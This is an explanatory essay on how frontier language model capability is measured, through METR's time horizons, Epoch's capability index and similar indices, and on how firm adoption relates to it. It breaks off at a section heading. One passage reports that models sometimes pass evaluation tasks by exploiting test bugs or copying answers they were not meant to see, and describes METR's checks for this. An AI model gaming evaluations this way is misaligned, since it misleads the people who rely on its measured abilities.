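# How fast frontier language models are improving, how fast firms are adopting them, and what this implies for work

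## What is measured, who measures it, and how growth rates are read

A frontier language model is one of the most capable language models at a given date. Several organisations estimate how quickly these models improve, others estimate how many firms use them, and forecasts about jobs usually combine both kinds of estimate.

The estimates are hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a leading measure of capability called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. It has been growing about tenfold a year, based on the measurements in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Adoption by firms seems to be growing much more slowly, and estimates of its level vary by source. The U.S. Census Bureau, in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), reported that between 17%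 and 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich, in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), gives 55.9% for September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, a company that handles spending for US businesses and can see which of them paid for an AI product in a given month.

All of these numbers can be right at once, because they describe different things.

### Four quantities

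Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what a model can do on tests. METR uses one suite of mostly software tasks. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, merges several dozen benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, so they are easy to score and to train on. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves, finds the recent speed-up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

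Performance on test tasks can differ from performance in real jobs. An employee's work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, involves other people, and often has no scoring rule. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, likens a two-hour test task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, which is less than an experienced colleague would finish. The gap between tests and real work may be large. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared test-based horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found the test-based ones 33 and 41 times longer at an 80% success rate. These multiples are rough because Naam inferred the test-based horizons from ECI scores, but their direction agrees with METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks.

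The adoption rate is the share of firms, or of workers, that use AI at all in a given period. A bakery with one chatbot subscription and a software company that runs thousands of AI agents each count as one adopting firm. Intensity of use is how much an adopter uses AI, measured in dollars, hours, messages or tokens (the small units of text in which AI companies bill). Among companies that pay for AI, those backed by venture capital spend a median of $76 per employee each month and those owned by private equity spend $7, according to Ramp data reported by TechInformed, a trade news site.

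In June 2026, Ramp shifted its focus to how intensively businesses use AI because, it said in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". That claim is hard to reconcile with Ramp's own index, which stood at 50.4% in March (*Business Spending Report Spring 2026*, 2026) and 55.9% six months later. The shift was still sensible, because a yes-or-no measure records nothing more about a firm after its first payment.

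### Who publishes the figures

Epoch AI is funded by donations and commissioned work. In its review of the previous year, Epoch AI (2026) reports raising $10.3 million and lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and for the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates. The method behind the ECI grew out of a paper that Google DeepMind commissioned, although Epoch launched the index independently. Epoch's customers therefore include companies whose models it ranks. Epoch publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest, but this does not remove the conflicts.

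METR tends to prioritise tests that bear on the risks of AI acting autonomously, and an organisation that studies a danger gains attention when the danger grows. But METR has been blunt about the limits of its own graph, adding a notice in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Access is a more practical constraint. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR and Epoch also overlap. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster on METR's staff, sat on Epoch's board, and METR was funding a benchmark that Epoch was building.

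Stanford HAI, a university institute, publishes the AI Index, a yearly compendium. It sells nothing that depends on what the Index finds, though it has an interest in keeping its wide readership. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies on the data company Quid for investment figures and on Epoch AI for the finances of the leading AI companies, so the same number in the Index and on Epoch's site is a single measurement.

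Statistical offices have the least stake in the results. The Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services"; since then, it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve note, 2026). Because the wording changed, figures from before and after do not form a single series.

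Payment companies observe spending directly, so they don't rely on survey respondents' faulty memories. However, they see only what their own customers pay for. JPMorganChase, which studies small businesses, counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, even if it later cancelled. Ramp has a product to promote and is dismissive of surveys, but it also publishes unfavorable results. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, the November update of Ramp's index, Ara Kharazian (2026) reported that AI spending rose just 1.65% in October and that assumptions of rapid growth were starting to break down.

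AI companies have the richest data, including usage records that nobody else can see, but they also have the most obvious interest in the results because they sell the product. They also decide what to release. Naam complains that Anthropic has published less about its internal use of AI than OpenAI has, which leaves outsiders able to compare only the companies that chose to disclose.

### Linear, exponential and S-shaped growth

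A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period: 10, 20, 30, 40. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor: 10, 20, 40, 80. S-shaped growth starts out looking exponential, is steepest halfway to a ceiling, and flattens as it nears that ceiling. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve. With t for time, the three are:

- linear: y = a + bt
- exponential: y = a × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time
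- logistic: y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, m the date at which y reaches half of it, and k the steepness

An adoption rate cannot pass 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. If the odds of a firm using AI (users divided by non-users) double every year, adoption follows a logistic curve. Starting from 5%, the share of firms using AI rises to about 10%, 17%, 30%, 46%, 63% and 77% over the next six years. The share's yearly growth rate drops from 90% to 23%, even though the odds keep doubling. Someone who looked only at the last two years would think that adoption was faltering.

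The lower part of an S-curve is almost impossible to tell apart from an exponential. This matters for capability because METR fits an exponential to its time horizons. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, the exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR does not fit a logistic curve, a type of S-curve, because it has seen no slowing and because, with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a sound reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

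Growth is also easy to misread on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting its curves. A "linear" trend in its analysis therefore means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an "exponential" trend would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

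### From a doubling time to a yearly factor

If a quantity doubles every d months, it doubles 12/d times a year and grows by a yearly factor of 2^(12/d). METR's original trend, for models from 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of 7 months, which is 1.71 doublings a year, or a factor of 3.3. With a larger set of tasks and only models since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months), or a factor of about 7 a year. For models since 2024 alone, its estimate was 89 days, or a factor of about 17 a year. "Tenfold" yearly growth, which corresponds to a doubling every 3.6 months, is a round number between the two more recent estimates.

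| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4.3 months | 2.8 | 7 times | 48 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times | about 100 times |
| 2.9 months (89 days) | 4.1 | 17 times | about 300 times |

A small difference in the assumed doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the guess to 24 in case the trend had sped up. A doubling time of 3.6 months would turn five hours into 50 in a year. By early March, a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours,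 too wide to establish the pace from this measurement alone.

If every time horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still accurate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different treatments of the human completion times behind METR's estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

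### Why points, hours and percentages do not compare

Adoption could not have grown tenfold, as task length did, because the share of firms using AI started too high. A share that starts at 18% can grow at most 5.6-fold before every firm uses AI, and one that starts at 56% cannot double. A low growth factor for adoption therefore doesn't prove that firms are lagging behind the models.

The percentage also depends on the unit counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of 2026, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of workers in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work.

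Percentage changes in ECI points are meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing point of water at 0. The 15% increase from 130 to 150 depends on this choice of scale. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the scale that Epoch first used, as Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability* (2026). Differences between scores are more informative, though Lewis argues that even their size depends on the curve that Epoch assumes when it converts test results into ability.

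Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but that does not mean the model is twice as capable. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one step would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even if the doubling time were perfectly steady, the difficulty of what models can do could rise at an uneven pace.

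Two measures can still be compared when they share a unit. For example, one can count the months between a model first completing a kind of task and firms paying for it, or compare growth in spending on AI with growth in revenue.

### From test scores to jobs

In public discussion, people often infer effects on workers directly from the growth in model capabilities. *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, describes people sharing METR's chart to imply, and sometimes state, that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects the inference that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs.

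Higher test scores affect employment only if the gains carry over to real work, where context is missing and goals are vague. Firms then have to adopt the models and use them heavily enough to change how much gets done. After that, the outcome depends on whether employers respond to the extra capacity by cutting staff, hiring fewer beginners, or keeping everyone and selling more. Delays add up across these steps, so a forecast can be right about the capability trend and still be years off on when jobs are affected. Stanford HAI reports that a third of surveyed organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within the coming year, though large-scale job losses had not yet appeared in overall employment data.

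## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years, because it can't distinguish between early weak models that all score near zero or later strong ones that all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The much later reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

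A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues still counted Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest part, among the most challenging tests in their data. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on this tier in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released nine months later.

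The other difficulty is missing data. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete grid would hold. Two models with no benchmark in common can't be compared directly, and a simple average of the available scores favours models that weren't tested on the hard benchmarks.

### Item response theory

To get around both problems, Epoch AI built the ECI on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The central formula is:

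expected score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, which Epoch calls its slope. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In exam theory, the result is the probability that a student answers one question correctly. Epoch applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so the result is the share of marks a model should earn. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

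Ho and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve for its simplicity. They assumed that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its ability but levels off when the test is far too easy or far too hard for it, and they used a smooth curve to approximate this pattern. They also acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

A benchmark's discrimination, or slope, determines how quickly scores rise around its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models of nearly equal ability, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range of ability.

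To see how the method handles missing results, suppose models A and B took an easy test and a hard one, but model C took only the hard one.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Simple average | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 130 (fixed) |
| Model B | 88% | 50% | 69% | 150 (fixed) |
| Model C | not taken | 65% | 65% | about 154 |

The calculation is easier with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because the formula then becomes a straight line: log-odds = a(θ − b).

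1. Fix the scale by setting A at 130 and B at 150.
2. A scores 50% on the easy test, so that test has a difficulty of 130. B's 88% is a log-odds of 2.0. B is 20 points above the difficulty, so the discrimination is 2.0/20 = 0.1.
3. B scores 50% on the hard test, so its difficulty is 150. A's 5% is a log-odds of −2.9 at 20 points below, which gives a discrimination of about 0.15.
4. C's 65% on the hard test is a log-odds of 0.62. Dividing by 0.15 puts C about 4 points above the test's difficulty, at 154.

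The simple average ranks B above C only because B also took an easy test. The fitted scale puts C ahead and predicts that C would have scored about 92% on the test it did not take.

C's position depends on one result, though, and you cannot tell from the table whether its developer trained it specifically for the hard test. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its normalised benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%.

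The example has five scores and five unknowns, so the formula fits it perfectly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores and about 250 unknowns. No set of values could reproduce every score, so their program searched for the values with the smallest squared errors. The fit accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The estimated abilities also correlated well with the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). Although the fit used no release dates or training budgets, the estimated abilities of frontier models rose roughly linearly over time.

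Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. When few models have done well on a benchmark, most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where large differences in difficulty barely change the expected score. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

### What the points mean

Benchmark results alone cannot fix the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so whoever builds the scale has to choose both arbitrarily. Adding 50 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves θ − b, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also gives the same predicted scores.

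Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them and has no other meaning. Epoch says it may revisit these two values as it adds new models and benchmarks.

Under the formula, a model 10 ECI points ahead of another should score higher on every benchmark, but how much higher depends on the test. The gap multiplies the model's odds on a benchmark by e^(10a). On WeirdML that is a factor of 2.2, and the expected score rises from 39% to 59% between ECI 140 and 150. On ARC-AGI the factor is 8.2, and the score rises from 25% to 72%. Between ECI 170 and 180, the same gap would raise the ARC-AGI score only from about 99.4% to 99.9%.

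Epoch holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As Lewis's objection implies, this is true only if the logistic curve is the right one. It is safer to compare a gap with a familiar one. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring gaps in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", though they concede that people's intuitions about such jumps are vague. On the public scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

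Epoch also relates its index to task length. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 10 points would mean roughly a fourfold increase. This relationship was observed in the data and could change.

A 10-point gap does not measure how much more useful a model is at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that even the two highest-scoring models on the ECI fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

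### The Bayesian revision and current scores

Epoch changed its fitting method in November 2026. The old method found the single best value for each model's ability. The new one is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values, each weighted by how well it agrees with the data. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), Epoch made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly.

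The program starts with very wide ranges for ability and difficulty. It then draws thousands of sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, favouring sets that would make the observed scores likely. Epoch publishes the average of each model's draws as its ECI, with an interval containing the middle 90% of them. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch rescales every draw to put them at exactly 130 and 150. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

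The probability that one model is more capable than another can be estimated as the share of draws in which it has the higher ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. In a standard run of 4,000 draws, this means that Astra had the higher ability in about 2,880. The probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 is 99%.

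These probabilities depend on the formula and on Epoch's choice of benchmarks. The 72% is not the chance that Astra will do better on a particular task, and it does not account for the possibility that the benchmarks as a whole may favour one company's models. Still, it is more informative than the scores published in October, when Epoch listed both Astra and Opus 5.5 at 169.

The revision changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, but it involves a technical choice that matters more as models approach perfect scores. The probability distribution that Epoch uses does not allow a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters 99.9% instead. Log-odds rise steeply near the top, from 4.6 at 99% to 6.9 at 99.9%. If a test as steep as ARC-AGI were the only evidence, a 99% score would put a model 22 points above the test's difficulty, and a 99.9% score would put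 it 33 points above. Tim H (2026) raised this problem on 17 November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The requirement of four mid-range scores limits it, because those scores also constrain the estimate, but Epoch keeps a qualifying model's near-perfect scores in the data.

The table gives general ECI scores from two periods. The earlier ones date from when Epoch first listed Astra.

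| Model | At Astra's first listing | October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – |

Astra's ECI score rose three points although the model did not change. The new method cannot explain the rise, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had already reported Astra's score as 169 on 23 October, before the revision. Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result can move the score of a model whose own results have not changed. ECI scores should therefore be reported with their date. Fable 5.2 set its record by five points, a margin larger than Astra's drift but of the same order of magnitude.

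### What a single number hides

Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, using only the benchmarks in each field. It puts them on the same scale as the general index, so a model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, used these scores to compare Astra's general result with its results in mathematics and software. Astra led the general index with 166, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 in mathematics, but only 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company using the general index to choose a model for its programmers would therefore have picked the model with the lower software score. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also ranks Fable 5.1 ahead in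 programming, with 70 on the firm's coding agent index to Astra's 67.

Ho and colleagues had seen the same kind of specialisation when they compared predicted scores with actual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

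Field scores are less steady than the general ECI because each draws on fewer benchmarks. Epoch will calculate one from as few as two benchmarks on which the model scores between 5% and 95%, so a difference of a point or two may be noise. But the general ECI does not show which abilities improved, and a three-point gain from mathematics alone would have different consequences for employment than a three-point gain from office tasks.

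### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes an alternative to the ECI called the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of test results. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25%. The company decides how much each test counts, whereas in the ECI a statistical fit determines each test's influence. An average with fixed weights is easier to understand, but it needs a result from every model on every test.

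The two indices ranked Astra differently when it came out. On the Intelligence Index, Astra scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. On the ECI, it was ahead of both. The rankings depend on which tests each index includes and how heavily it weights them, so they can differ without either being wrong. A narrow lead that appears in only one index is therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

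Artificial Analysis replaces tests as they saturate. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this reason (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* also lists MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench among the retired tests. Replacing tests keeps the index useful for choosing a model today, but scores from before and after a change aren't comparable. Astra's score, for example, fell from 61 to 57 between early September and late October because the index changed. To follow progress over time, the company introduced a separate Progress Index alongside version 5. Epoch instead keeps old tests in its data because they make it possible to compare early models with later ones.

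Version 5 was also the first in which most of the index came from hidden material, with 60% now based on private test sets or held-out answers. One addition is FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the company Cognition that measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept a model's change. Keeping questions private prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Cognition also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells its own coding agent.

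In the new version, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it, or plans to) widened from 3 points to 12. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models to public tests, which would help them less now that Artificial Analysis hides more of the tasks. But Artificial Analysis made the tasks harder at the same time, which could have widened the gap on its own.

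### Flawed tests and tuned models

All of these indices inherit the faults of their benchmarks. Epoch has begun to review benchmarks individually, and Mantell and Stewart reported eight results in October. Epoch graded only one benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four. Eight reviews are too few to show how common flaws are across the field.

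Errors in a test's answer key distort capability estimates most near the top of the scale. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every question correctly scores about 90%, a log-odds of 2.2. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula would place that model about 10 points above the test's difficulty, however capable it was. Some benchmark owners have repaired their tests. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index uses a refined 1,000-question edition of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in its own test of factual knowledge.

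Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the test. EconoTimes (2026) describes an extreme case. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzle test above, recorded 62.7% for Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system. OpenAI highlighted the higher figure in its announcement. Both results are real, but if the test had the original ARC-AGI's slope, they would imply abilities 30 points apart.

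Combining dozens of benchmarks limits the influence of any one bad test. Epoch's Bayesian method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so erratic results count less toward a model's score. Neither safeguard helps when many tests err in the same direction, which tuning models to benchmarks could cause.

Developers can make a model look better than it is by publishing only flattering results or by training it towards particular tests. Epoch counters selective reporting by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It has no comparable remedy for training towards tests, and acknowledges that the ECI may overestimate some models as a result. Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far their models trail the leading closed ones.

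Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to design meaningful tests at the frontier. Keeping test questions hidden solves only part of this problem, because developers can still train on tasks of the same type. Some of the resulting improvement will be genuine skill.

Testing models on a new version of an old task can help separate skill from familiarity. Epoch did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old and well covered in models' training data. Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest difficulty. In the sequel, released in 2026, it won 35% at the hardest difficulty. The sequel's hardest difficulty is easier than the original's, so the higher win rate does not show that Astra plays the sequel better. But a model that relied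 entirely on training data about the first game would probably have done much worse on the second.

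## Measuring capability by the length of task a model can finish

ECI points can rank models, but they have no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon is easier to picture because it expresses capability in hours of human work, and its graph has become one of the best-known charts in AI. Transformer reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, considers the time horizon the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR is more cautious because of how it converts test runs into hours.

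### From test runs to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. The researchers wrote the other 66, which are single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing longer. A computer scores every task.

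| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing financial trades so that it runs 30 times faster |

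METR then pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. For the 2025 paper, they spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one tester takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The mean leaves out failed attempts, which made up almost half of the attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

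METR then connects each model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps, and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task in the main set, and METR now uses six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives a graded score, the run succeeds when the score reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

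Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a bug in the test or copying an answer they were not supposed to see. METR searches the runs for such cases using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including these checks, repairs to broken tasks, and restarts.

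Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is 50%. The main difference from the ECI is that METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people needed, whereas Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores.

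The fit also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so four variants of a task together count twice as much as a task with no variants, rather than four times as much.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that when METR first measured OpenAI's GPT-5, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. METR reads such figures off the fitted curve, and these two are enough to recover the curve and predict GPT-5's success rate on tasks of any other length.

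1. The 50% horizon gives h directly: 137 minutes.
2. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The natural logarithm of 137/25 is 1.701. The steepness β is therefore 1.386/1.701, or about 0.815.
3. For a one-hour task, the logarithm of 137/60 is 0.826. Multiplying by 0.815 gives log-odds of 0.67, which is a success rate of 66%.
4. For an eight-hour task, the logarithm of 137/480 is −1.254. The log-odds are −1.02, and the success rate is 26%.

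This curve is shallow. GPT-5 should still complete about a quarter of the eight-hour tasks, but its success rate rises from 50% to 80% only when tasks are more than five times shorter. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five should therefore look at the 80% horizon.

At a 99% success rate, GPT-5's curve gives a task length of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but this is an extrapolation from the 50% and 80% figures.

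### What a time horizon is not

The hours in a time horizon describe how long the task takes a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work for two hours on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives a model the same kind of two-hour task every day might therefore see it succeed nearly always or almost never.

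A model cannot reach a long horizon by repeating short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems and the person has to remember what they already tried.

Finally, the horizon does not measure how much of a job a model can do. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, a task's length is the time it would take someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained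 the code. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that counts as eight hours in METR's suite could take someone who already knows the code an hour.

### From seven months to 4.3

The 2025 paper estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At 80% reliability, it doubled every 204 days.

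Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this trend than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models. If a test suite happens to contain two-hour tasks that are unusually easy for models, it overstates every model's horizon but hardly changes the growth rate.

The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. An early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the longer horizons came partly from models learning to recover from mistakes.

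In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR says it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

The new doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, and the original seven months cover different periods and use different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show how much progress has sped up, though it is often read that way. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019 and 165 days for models since 2023. Switching to version 1.1 lowered the figure for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. So roughly half of the drop comes from looking only at recent models, and the other half comes mostly from the new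 tasks.

The new tasks steepened the trend because they lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it describes as a natural result of expanding the suite without strict rules for selecting tasks. The intervals around the two doubling times overlap (129 to 211 days before the change and 107 to 161 after), but changing the tasks still shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same.

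METR's figures, like ECI scores, need a version and a date. METR has published time horizons for o3 ranging from 78 to 121 minutes, and in March 2026 it corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

### The ceiling of the old tasks

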